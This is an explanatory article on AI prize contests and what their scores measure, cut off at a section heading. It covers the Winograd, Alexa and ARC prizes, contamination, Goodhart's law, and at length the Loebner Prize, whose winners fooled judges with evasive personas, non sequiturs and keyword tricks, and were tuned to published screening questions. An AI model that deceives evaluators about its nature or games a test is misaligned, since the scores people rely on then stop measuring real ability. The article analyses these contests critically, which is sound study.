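# Prize Contests for Machine Intelligence and What They Have and Have Not Measured

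## What is a prize challenge, and when does its score measure anything?

A prize challenge is a public contest in which entrants compete under published rules for money, a title or a rank. In artificial intelligence, sponsors have held such contests for programs that hold a conversation, work out what a pronoun refers to, compress text, prove theorems or solve unfamiliar puzzles. Most sponsors hope the winning score will also provide evidence about intelligence, or about some part of it such as common sense or reasoning. Whether it does depends largely on the rules.

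*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrower definition, which requires an objective function that ranks the entries, a limited period, and independent teams working in parallel. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests. Their definition suits those contests well, but fits conversation contests less well because the scores come from human judges' impressions.

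Every prize challenge has a task, entry conditions, a scoring rule and a reward. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that researchers ran once, in July 2016, is a small example. The task was to say which person or thing a pronoun refers to in a short passage. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the first round had 60 such problems. One entry condition, listed on the organisers' site, Commonsense Reasoning, was a paper describing the program, and the committee could demand a demonstration if it found the description implausible. The scoring rule was the share of correct answers, with blanks counted as wrong. Under the challenge's rules, the reward was $25,000 for the first team to score 90 per cent in both rounds. Four contestants took part, and the best scored 58 per cent, so the organisers awarded no prize.

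The entry conditions get the least attention of the four, though they determine whose ability the score measures. The Alexa Prize, a contest in spoken conversation, was open to university teams that Amazon selected, and each received a $250,000 research grant. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a company with its own large model could have built at the time.

### Kinds of prize

A best-entry prize goes to the highest-ranked entry each time the contest is held, however weak that entry is. The Loebner Prize for human-like conversation was of this kind. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, insisted on holding the contest and giving an award every year. Such an award is evidence only that the winner beat the other entries that day.

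The sponsor of a threshold prize, such as the $25,000 Winograd prize, pays only if an entry reaches a level set in advance. If the prize goes unpaid, we learn at least that no entrant reached that level. Payment is informative only if the organisers chose the level well, which they must do before they know what kinds of program will be entered.

Other contests centre on a leaderboard, a public ranking of entries by score that organisers often update during the contest. Entrants can tune their programs to this ranking, so careful organisers decide the final order with a hidden test set, a group of problems and answers that they withhold from entrants. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, works this way. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions, about ten per team, and the best scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles, according to the organisers' technical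 report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Some sponsors also pay for papers or ideas. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, the top paper award was worth $50,000, twice the $25,000 paid for the top score. A jury can use such awards to reward a promising method that scores badly, but its decision then depends on a kind of judgement that numerical scoring doesn't require.

Sponsors mix these forms. In the fifth Alexa Prize contest, in 2023, Amazon paid $250,000 to the overall winner and another $250,000 for scientific innovation. It reserved a $1 million research grant for meeting its standard for conversation, which no team, including the winner, met. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed English text, pays in proportion to the improvement, which makes it a threshold prize with many small thresholds.

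A contest can also change form from one year to the next while keeping its name. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a 2026 target of 85 per cent, but this is the last official Kaggle contest on that set of puzzles, and the grand prize will go to the top score. Somebody will presumably collect the prize, which went unclaimed last year, but the payment alone will not be evidence that anyone reached 85 per cent. The companion track, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, is still a threshold contest and offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100 per cent. ARC Prize plans to close 2026 submissions on 2 November and announce the results on 4 December.

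### Turing's imitation game

Several conversation contests descend from a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

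Later organisers turned the forecast into a pass mark that Turing had not proposed, under which a program that fooled 30 per cent of the judges had passed "the Turing test". His 70 per cent was a guess about computing around 2000, whereas his criterion compared the machine's success rate with the man's. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the difference fairly often, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. The contests also changed who takes part. In the usual version, a judge has to tell programs from human participants, called confederates.

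Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking and still think very differently from a person. Failing the game would then prove little. Shieber makes the same point in logical terms, saying that on Turing's argument, passing is sufficient for intelligent behaviour but not necessary.

Another of Turing's remarks has held up less well. He considered whether the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man, but he thought a large effect of this kind was unlikely and did not investigate the theory of the game. That omission is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a prize gives contestants a reason to work out the theory.

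### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can observe the thing of interest, such as a personality trait, only through a test.

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark, a task with a fixed method of scoring, that consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its questions are public, so a language model can see them or close copies during training. It can then answer correctly from memory, which raises its score even though it has become no better at arithmetic. This has probably happened. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report that performance dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions, and they judge that this contamination has likely contributed to the rise in scores over the years.

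They nevertheless call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths. Their other reservation is about using "math problems" to support a claim about "logical reasoning", which is broader than the task. New questions deal with memorisation, but this reservation would remain even if no model had seen any of the questions in advance.

GSM8K is the worked example in a much larger review. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, up to 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area:

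- 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to test, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3 per cent took their test items solely from whatever datasets were readily accessible, and another 27.0 per cent did so in part.
- 53.4 per cent presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.
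- 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Neglecting statistics is especially awkward for a contest, because its result is a ranking. The 58 per cent score in the Winograd contest rests on 60 problems. If those problems are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, and the program's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 70 per cent. A rival five points behind might have been just as good. The verdict on the grand prize was much safer than the ranking, because even the top of that range is far below the required 90 per cent.

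The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most articles had one primary reviewer, and when the team reviewed 46 of them twice, agreement was moderate (0.524 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is indirect evidence about prize contests, many of which have corporate or private sponsors.

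Contests may well guard against cheating better than the average benchmark does. Sculley and colleagues argue that contest organisers have had to develop working defences, and that evaluators of modern AI systems should borrow them. This is a good argument about stolen answers, but it doesn't address the choice of task. The first Loebner Prize went to a program that won without leaked answers, even though Shieber describes its conversation as essentially nonsense.

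Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep the techniques that do well on it, and over time the surviving techniques fit that particular test. A cash prize adds to the pressure because contestants win it by meeting the contest's rule.

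### Leakage, contamination, harnesses and open weights

Leakage occurs when an entry can use information about the answers that it should not have. Sculley and colleagues recall a mundane example from a Kaggle contest on detecting signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could predict the labels from the file dates.

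Contamination is leakage in which test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It is harder to rule out than leakage from a stray timestamp, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text whose contents outsiders rarely know.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. A score can depend on the harness, so ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, names the harness used when it reports a score of 62.7 per cent for an OpenAI model. That harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects.

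An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so organisers can test it on their own machines. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that standard, a model that runs only on its developer's servers can take a hidden test only once.

### The main contests, 1991 to 2026

The table lists the largest reward in each contest, which is often not what the winner received. An unpaid top prize also doesn't prove that machines never reached the required level. By 2019 several systems had passed 90 per cent on Winograd problems, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but there was no longer a prize to claim because the sponsor had withdrawn after the contest's only running, in 2016. The Alexa Prize grant, by contrast, was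 on offer throughout, and Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* confirms that no team had earned it before the fifth contest either. The starting date of that series comes from *Advancing open domain dialog*, a paper on the fifth contest.

| Years | Contest and sponsor | Task | Largest reward | Paid? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2019 | Loebner Prize (Hugh Loebner) | Converse so that judges take the program for a human | $100,000 for passing the full test; the best entry of 1991 won $1,500 | No; the best-entry prize was paid | Shieber |
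| 2016 | Winograd Schema Challenge (Nuance Communications) | Say what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | $25,000 for 90% in both rounds | No | Davis and colleagues; Commonsense Reasoning |
| 2016–2023 | Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge (Amazon) | Hold a coherent, engaging conversation for 20 minutes | $1 million research grant, which also required a rating of 4.0 out of 5 | No | Amazon; *Advancing open domain dialog* |
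| 2025 | ARC Prize 2025 (ARC Prize) | Solve unfamiliar static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Grand prize; the top score won $25,000 | No | ARC Prize |
| 2026 | ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 track (ARC Prize) | The same kind of puzzle | Grand prize for the top score, from a $700,000 pool | Results due 4 December | ARC Prize |
| 2026 | ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 track (ARC Prize) | Explore and solve game-like environments without instructions | $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100% | Results due 4 December | ARC Prize |

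## How did the Loebner Prize work, and what did its winners learn to do?

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest with a committee headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Shieber, who served as a referee, the committee planned for almost two years and realised early on that no program of the time could pass Turing's test as he had described it. It therefore required judges to keep to one declared topic at each terminal and to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Shieber notes that Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that limiting judges' questions leads people to overestimate existing programs.

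### Boston, 8 November 1991

The committee recruited judges and confederates through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and it chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Programs were harder to find. The Computer Museum in Boston, which hosted the contest, announced that there had been more than 130 requests for application materials, but Epstein told the science magazine Discover (1992) that the actual entries were "not many more than were accepted". The committee accepted six.

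Ten judges were to spend about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four confederates. On the day, three of the rented computers failed to communicate with the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee started with only two confederates and cut each conversation to about seven minutes to suit the reporters' deadlines.

The programs' topics were Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships, and school as a seven-year-old sees it. One confederate, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare, and the other, Lisette Gozo, about women's clothing.

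The referees struggled to say what the two restrictions meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. Under that rule, a judge discussing Washington could ask about zoos but not whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket. When a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees could not agree whether the question was still about Shakespeare. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays.

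### The ranking and the line

Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won that year's $1,500 prize. Each judge also drew a line in the ranking to separate the terminals they thought were human from the rest. These lines did not affect the prize, but the result that made the news came from them.

Both confederates finished above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's *PC Therapist*, which offered whimsical conversation, came third and won the prize. Five of the ten judges mistook it for a human. Two made the same mistake about a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, and one about the simulated child. In all, the judges misjudged programs in 8 of 60 decisions, or 13 per cent. They misjudged humans at about the same rate, since three of them took Clay for a machine (3 of 20 decisions, if nobody misjudged Gozo). At least one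 did so because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

By the 30 per cent pass mark that later organisers used, *PC Therapist* passed the Turing test at the first attempt. The host museum's newsletter carried the headline *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992). Weintraub left out "restricted" and advertised his program as the first to pass the test, until Dennett threatened to sue. The evidence is thin even for the restricted test, because only ten judges took part. Five of them took the program for a human, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 per cent.

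The missing confederates also biased the line. The committee had told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were programs. Suppose a judge follows this instruction and puts *k* terminals on the human side, where *k* is 2 or more, but leaves *h* of the two real humans on the machine side. The human side then holds 2 − *h* humans, so the number of programs on it is

*k* − (2 − *h*) = *k* − 2 + *h*,

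which is never less than *h*. Each mistake about a human therefore forced at least one mistake in a program's favour. The reverse did not hold, because a judge could put both humans and an extra program on the human side. With four confederates present, a judge could have misjudged one or two of them and still made no mistake about a program.

Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein's reply, which Shieber quotes, suggests an even smaller effect. Two judges ignored the instruction and put only one terminal on the human side, so each must have taken at least one confederate for a machine. If the three mistakes about Clay were the only ones of their kind, at most one came from a judge who followed the instruction, so the instruction forced at most one error. Epstein also pointed out that three of the five judges who took *PC Therapist* for human had ranked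 it above one or both confederates. The instruction could not have caused that ranking, so we have to look at the program to explain it.

### Why nobody could fault whimsical conversation

Shieber observes that whimsical conversation is a style of talking and hardly a topic at all. A program that talks about Burgundy can get a vineyard wrong, and one that talks about marriage can lose track of who left whom, but whimsical conversation requires neither accurate facts nor a consistent thread. Nonsense was therefore compatible with the program's stated topic, and when a reply occasionally happened to fit the conversation, a judge could take it as a sign of wit.

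In an example from Discover, a judge asked *PC Therapist* whether it made a living by saying unpredictable things, and it replied with a proverb about hope and despair, then a wish for a nap. Epstein's explanation was that we tolerate nonsense from poets, wise men and the mentally ill, and still accept them as human. One less tolerant judge typed that PacMan had been more intellectually exciting.

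The ban on trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it word for word. When Shieber pointed out that this broke the rules, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, but that broke them too, and he could not name a legal question that would expose the program. Shieber thought the problem was far too hard for an annual prize, but he said that Weintraub had found a loophole and heartily deserved to win.

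### One reply, step by step

Most of the techniques came from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, a therapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. If the patient typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" and repeated the statement. This was acceptable in a therapist's role because nobody expects such a therapist to offer facts or opinions.

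*PC Therapist* did much the same in Boston. One judge wrote that it had been a long day, that "Now I think I'm ready for some fun", and that the weather wasn't very pleasant, and then asked for a joke that might lift the clouds. Shieber's analysis of the reply allows us to reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. **Find a keyword.** The message contains "weather" and "clouds", and either could have triggered a stored line: "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it."
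2. **Copy a sentence.** The program takes the judge's remark about being ready for fun.
3. **Reverse the pronouns.** "I" becomes "you" and "I'm" becomes "you're", which gives "now you think you're ready for some fun".
4. **Add a stock opening.** The program puts "Why do you need to tell me" in front and a question mark at the end.
5. **Add some colour.** The reply ends with a long typed groan.

No step requires the program to recognise that the judge asked for a joke. But a judge who has just asked for one may well supply the connection, reading the old quip about the weather as an answer and the groan as a comment on it.

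The method fails when a sentence needs more than a swap of words. The same judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" Swapping the pronouns gave "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" The verb in the closing tag had to change with its subject, but a word-for-word swap doesn't change it.

Accounts of how the program worked differ. According to Discover, it parsed sentences by identifying each word's part of speech and working out how the words related. Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer who later won the prize, could find no published description. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), he inferred from the transcripts that the program was probably an ELIZA derivative that matched keywords in a database. The mistake with "aren't i" supports Hutchens's account, because a program that had parsed the sentence would have had the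 information it needed to get the tag right.

### PARRY and the excusing persona

Colby, whose entry fooled two judges in 1991, had shown two decades earlier how much a program could achieve with a well-chosen persona. His program PARRY imitated a patient with paranoia. It searched each message for patterns he had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and it kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger and a threat raised fear. Mistrust depended on both, so it rose with them. All three fell after a friendly or neutral message. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the current values, such as a list of counter-attacks.

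When PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the old topic or brought up a new one. A paranoid patient might do any of these. In one interview a psychiatrist asked how the patient liked the hospital, and PARRY replied, "I don't communicate very much with others." The reply doesn't answer the question, but it sounds guarded, as a paranoid patient's would.

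In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview a patient and the program PARRY by teletype. The psychiatrists did not know that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. Among computer scientists who took the same test, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

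Both results are close to chance, but with only 41 replies the psychiatrists' true success rate could be between about 36 and 66 per cent, so the test would have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The design also made PARRY's task easier, because the interviewers had no reason to look for a machine, and the judges, who were looking for one, could not ask questions. Colby and Hilf acknowledge that PARRY would fail if expert judges conducted the interviews.

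Weizenbaum answered with a parody, which Shieber quotes. He announced a perfect model of an autistic patient, which needed only a typewriter with no computer attached because it never responded. The joke relies on a crude idea of autism, but its logic is sound. If a program imitates a condition that includes not responding, its silence isn't evidence against the imitation. Shieber called this trick "PARRY's finesse" and considered Weintraub's whimsy an example of it.

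### Declared topics, 1992 to 1994

Weintraub used the same approach in 1992, with the topic "men vs. women", and won again, against only two other programs. In the third contest his topic was "liberal or conservative". Education Week's *Answers* (1994) reports that three programs competed against five humans that time, and that judges thought the humans discussing abortion and martial arts were programs.

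Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with a different approach. His program, TIPS, answered typed questions about one subject from a store of prepared text. It was more an information system than a simulated person, and Hutchens thought the rule that kept judges to a declared subject suited it perfectly. TIPS is probably the clearest case of that rule rewarding something useful, since a program like it could answer the public's questions about a real subject.

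### Any topic, from 1995

In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic restriction, and judges could ask trick questions or type gibberish. All the judges that year worked in or around the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than before. He attributes this to the new rule and says the choice of judges made it worse, but the two effects can't be separated using one contest.

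Whalen responded by giving his program a character whose life would limit the conversation. The character was a cleaner who had no opinions about books or newspapers because he could barely read, and who had missed prime-time television because he worked nights. He also had a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio. Whalen hoped judges would ask about it, and he had stored answers in the program for them.

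Some judges asked about the job, and the program handled those questions fairly well. But it also swore at one judge, and when the judge objected, it could only reply "Huh?" and "Beats me". Whalen concluded afterwards that judges preferred their own topics to any the program raised, and that they tolerated irrelevant replies more readily than "I don't know". The judges agreed that his program had the best-defined personality but gave it no credit for that.

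Weintraub also won the unrestricted contest, his fourth victory in five years. Whalen thought he had lost because he refused to use non sequiturs. Without the topic restriction, the rules no longer protected whimsical answers, but an evasive program could still win because the prize went to the best entry, so it only had to beat the other programs.

### Hutchens and the month-long program

Hutchens wanted to show that something was wrong with the contest by winning it after a month's work. He set aside February 1996 and began by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He learned that most questions began with words such as "what" or "where", that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones, and that the biggest giveaway was word-for-word repetition. He also read an article by a confederate who had been rated the most human participant in 1994 and credited his success to being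 irritable and rude. Hutchens gave his program, HeX, his own first name, home town and sense of humour.

HeX tried a series of methods in turn. It first looked for a keyword with a stored reply that it had not yet used. If it found none, it checked for familiar traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. If neither method produced a reply, it ran a text generator called MegaHAL and used the output only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords. If that also failed, HeX used one of hundreds of templates to turn the judge's words into an evasive answer. As a late resort, it accused the judge of bad grammar.

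MegaHAL, which Hutchens also entered separately, is an early and very small relative of today's language models. It chose each word by looking at the two before it, using frequencies from a body of text. If the previous two words are *u* and *v*, the estimated probability that the next word is *w* is

P(*w* | *u*, *v*) = (number of times *u v w* occurs) / (number of times *u v* occurs as the start of a three-word sequence).

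Text built this way is often grammatical for a few words at a time but usually makes no sense overall. Hutchens trained HeX on transcripts of previous Loebner contests, partly as a joke, and expected it to come last, but it won.

He wrote the paper before the contest, although it is dated December 1997, so the result tested his prediction. A program written in a month beat rivals that had taken years. This is good evidence that studying the judges' habits was more effective than working for a long time on a conversation system.

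One of Hutchens's complaints was that judges saw each character as it appeared on the screen, so he had to simulate human typing speed, pauses and errors. One earlier contestant had made a program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article on the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, describes rules on typing speed that kept judges from identifying programs by their fast typing. In 2017 the organisers finally switched to sending whole messages, which made simulated typing pointless.

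CONVERSE, which David Levy entered, seemed alive in another way, by displaying strong opinions about a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. An up-to-date opinion suggests a person who follows the news, but a programmer can type one in on the morning of the contest.

### ALICE, and more patterns

Richard Wallace won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with ALICE, which took ELIZA's approach much further. Each of ALICE's rules pairs a pattern with a reply. A pattern can contain a wildcard, so one rule can match "My name is" followed by anything, and the reply can reuse whatever filled the gap. A rule can also tell the program to look up a simpler sentence. "Could you tell me what a violin is" and "Do you know what a violin is" can both lead to the rule for "What is a violin", so the author writes the answer only once. With enough rules, such a program can handle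 a large part of ordinary small talk.

Pattern matching is weak on questions that nobody has anticipated. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that when Dartmouth College hosted the 2000 contest, asking what the letter M looks like upside down separated people from programs especially well. A person can picture the letter and answer W, but a pattern-matching program needs a rule for the question. A programmer who reads the transcript can easily add that rule before the next contest without giving the program any general ability to turn shapes over. ALICE still won against five other programs, and at least one judge mistook three of the four human confederates for machines.

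### Longer talks, screening questions and Elbot

By 2006 each judge had 25 minutes per conversation. MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006) reports that none of the programs could keep a conversation going for long. Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist who judged that year, saw no progress since he last judged in 2001. Rollo Carpenter, who won in 2005 and 2006, complained that contestants got no feedback on why they had failed. They could study transcripts, as Hutchens had, but transcripts don't record what the judges were thinking.

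The organisers also began to screen entries. In 2007 they used simple questions about the time, the contest itself, everyday objects ("What is a hammer for?"), comparisons of speed, and things said earlier in the conversation. These questions should have encouraged entrants to work on memory and common knowledge. Chip Vivant's *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections* describes how one entrant responded. He had a notebook full of features to build, and when the organisers brought the deadline forward to May, he used the screening questions to decide which to cut. This was a sensible use of five months, and it meant that he built the program to fit the published questions.

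In the 2008 final, each judge had five minutes to hold two simultaneous conversations, one with a program and one with a human, and had to say which was which. Elbot, a program by Fred Roberts, fooled three of the twelve judges. Two other finalists, including Eugene Goostman, fooled one each. With so few judges, Elbot's 25 per cent success rate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 57 per cent. Fooling one more judge would have taken it past the customary 30 per cent mark.

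Rankings from such small panels also depend heavily on who the judges are. In 2011 a panel of adults and a panel of children ranked the same four finalists. The adults put Rosette first and Tutor last, while the children put Rosette last and Tutor joint first. In 2014 the four adult judges gave the two lowest finalists average ranks of 3.25 and 3.5, a gap that one judge could create by moving one program down a single place.

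### Mitsuku and the last contest

The program Mitsuku finished last in 2014, but it had won in 2013 and won again every year from 2016 to 2019. Steve Worswick wrote it in the pattern language that Wallace had created for ALICE. Five wins in seven years are hard to attribute to luck with the judges, so Mitsuku was probably the strongest regular entrant of its time. The wins are also evidence that hand-written patterns were still good enough to win almost twenty years after ALICE's first success.

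| Years | Rules | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | One declared topic per terminal | Joseph Weintraub (1991, 1992, 1993), Thomas Whalen (1994) |
| 1995–2007 | Any topic | Weintraub (1995), Jason Hutchens (1996), David Levy (1997), Robby Garner (1998, 1999), Richard Wallace (2000, 2001, 2004), Kevin Copple (2002), Juergen Pirner (2003), Rollo Carpenter (2005, 2006), Robert Medeksza (2007) |
| 2008–2018 | Any topic, with simultaneous conversations with a program and a human | Fred Roberts (2008), Levy (2009), Bruce Wilcox (2010, 2011, 2014, 2015), Mohan Embar (2012), Steve Worswick (2013, 2016, 2017, 2018) |
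| 2019 | Public voting, with no human confederates | Worswick (2019) |

In 2019 the organisers moved the contest to Swansea and dropped the Turing test. Over four days, visitors, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs that they knew to be programs, and both they and a jury voted. The most humanlike chatbot and the best overall received separate honours. A program could now win by being entertaining, without deceiving anyone. Worswick entered Mitsuku again and won the title in what was the last contest.

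### The prizes that nobody won

Besides the annual bronze medal, Loebner offered a silver medal with $25,000 for passing a "limited" Turing test and a gold medal with $100,000 for passing the "full" one, according to Salon (2003), which calls the criteria for "full" a little vague. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that the main prize was still unclaimed 25 years after the first contest. No one had won either the silver or the gold when the series ended.

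The rules for winning the $100,000 grand prize changed over time. As Hutchens describes the early rules, a program would have won if its median rank was better than that of at least one human. Loebner later required the winner to handle sound and images as well. Hutchens complained that this was far beyond the technology of the day and removed the main incentive to enter. A text-only program could then no longer win the gold medal, however well it conversed, so the unpaid $100,000 is not evidence of how well programs conversed in those years.

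In its later form, the silver medal required only text, but a program had to be indistinguishable from a person and also convince the judges that the human was the machine. Entrants who wanted to win something could aim for the bronze, which required only that their program be a little less obviously mechanical than the other finalists.

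## When is a problem ready for a prize?

Shieber reported on the 1991 contest mainly to argue that Loebner should not have started it. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that passing Turing's test would demonstrate intelligence, but he objected that a prize for passing it would not help anyone build a machine that could. He based this objection on a general account of when prizes work.

### Shieber's two conditions

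Shieber took his model from aviation. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-of-eight course. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor, pedalled by Bryan Allen.

Shieber thinks the Kremer Prize succeeded because it had a clear purpose and its task lay just beyond the technology of the time. Kremer wanted to draw people into a field in which, Shieber says, nobody was actively building aircraft, and by 1977 several teams were flying substantial distances. The aerodynamics, physiology and materials science were already well understood in 1959. An older French prize, which nobody ever won, set a task too far beyond existing technology. The newspaper *La Justice* offered it for a nonstop human-powered flight from Paris to Versailles and back, at a time when flying one metre at a height of ten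 centimetres was enough to win a different award.

Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize met neither condition. Its application form gave the purpose as furthering "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", and he could not see how the contest did so. It had produced publicity, but much of that misled the public. Dennett had suggested that the contest might teach us something about the participants' psychology, but its organizers had not designed it as a controlled experiment. The prize committee itself knew that the task in Turing's original test was far out of reach.

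Shieber illustrated the danger with an imaginary prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. It is a best-entry prize with a contest every year, and the first winner is a clever man with big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, which is too soon to invent the aerofoil, so everybody builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. (Epstein had said much the same of artificial intelligence after the Boston contest.)

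The reasoning behind the joke goes like this:

1. When the basic science is missing, nobody can reach the goal between one contest and the next.
2. A best-entry prize still pays somebody every time.
3. The winner is whoever does slightly better by existing means, because research on the missing science doesn't raise next year's score.
4. Contestants therefore refine the existing means, and anyone who judges the field by the contest concludes that it has stood still.

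Shieber thought that an easier task would not solve the problem either. His example was the Message Understanding Conferences, where programs extracted specified facts from texts. Over several conferences, entrants had moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and filling in templates, because these suited the restricted task. He concluded that any test of behaviour limited enough for the programs of the time would reward things incidental to intelligence and be scientifically uninteresting.

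He therefore proposed that a committee of experts should reward important ideas, and only when one appeared. The Fredkin Foundation had set a partial precedent in 1983, when it endowed the Leibniz award for automatic theorem proving. The award offered $100,000 for the first major new theorem whose proof depended essentially on a machine. A mathematical committee would decide what counted as major, and smaller awards went to promising research in the meantime.

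The weak point in this argument is the phrase "just beyond". A team at Southampton University got a human-powered aircraft off the ground in 1961, but turning it was much harder, and nobody flew the figure of eight for another sixteen years. By then Kremer had raised the prize to £50,000, which Shieber doesn't mention. The Loebner Prize's organisers expected a program to pass within 10 to 20 years. If they had been right, their goal would have been about as far off as Kremer's, so the number of years can't separate a ready problem from a premature one. Shieber's better criterion is whether the problem still requires a basic discovery, which is hard to know beforehand.

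### Loebner's reply

Loebner replied in the same issue of Communications of the ACM. He wrote that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reports that primitive early winners did not worry him, because he saw their inadequacies as "incentives for others to enter the contest". He also said he looked forward to the Shieber Prize.

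He thought the springs example supported his side. He argued that contestants would have time to consider long-term goals because a reward was certain every year. And if people had tried hard to fly with springs, they might have learned about stress and strain sooner and built more comfortable carriages, sparing Mozart a painful ride to Vienna in 1781.

A rough calculation helps to show how much of this is right. Suppose a programmer who relies on tricks has a chance *q* of winning the annual prize *w* each year. Suppose also that giving up tricks for *N* years of research would bring a chance *p* of winning the grand prize *G*. On prize money alone, the research is worthwhile if

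*pG* > *Nqw*.

By 2003 the annual prize was $2,000 and the grand prize $100,000. A programmer who won the annual prize one year in four would earn $10,000 over twenty years, so research would be the better bet if it offered more than a one-in-ten chance of the grand prize. The annual prize was therefore too small to lure anyone away from a promising line of research. In Shieber's example of a flight contest held in 1492, however, the chance of winning the grand prize is practically zero, so contestants always do better by jumping with springs. Loebner's reply works only if the goal is within reach, which Shieber denied.

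The calculation leaves out wages, which would dwarf both sums for a professional laboratory. That goes some way to explaining who entered.

Loebner's prediction about entrants came partly true. The field halved in 1992, when Weintraub won again ("Bigger springs had prevailed", Shieber wrote), but Salon counted more than 40 entries for 2002. Loebner himself called their quality "pretty gruesome", and he had not read the previous year's transcripts. The closest result to the by-product he hoped for may be the pattern language that Wallace built for ALICE, which other programmers adopted, although it's unclear whether the prize had much to do with it.

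### Dennett's school figures and Minsky's $100

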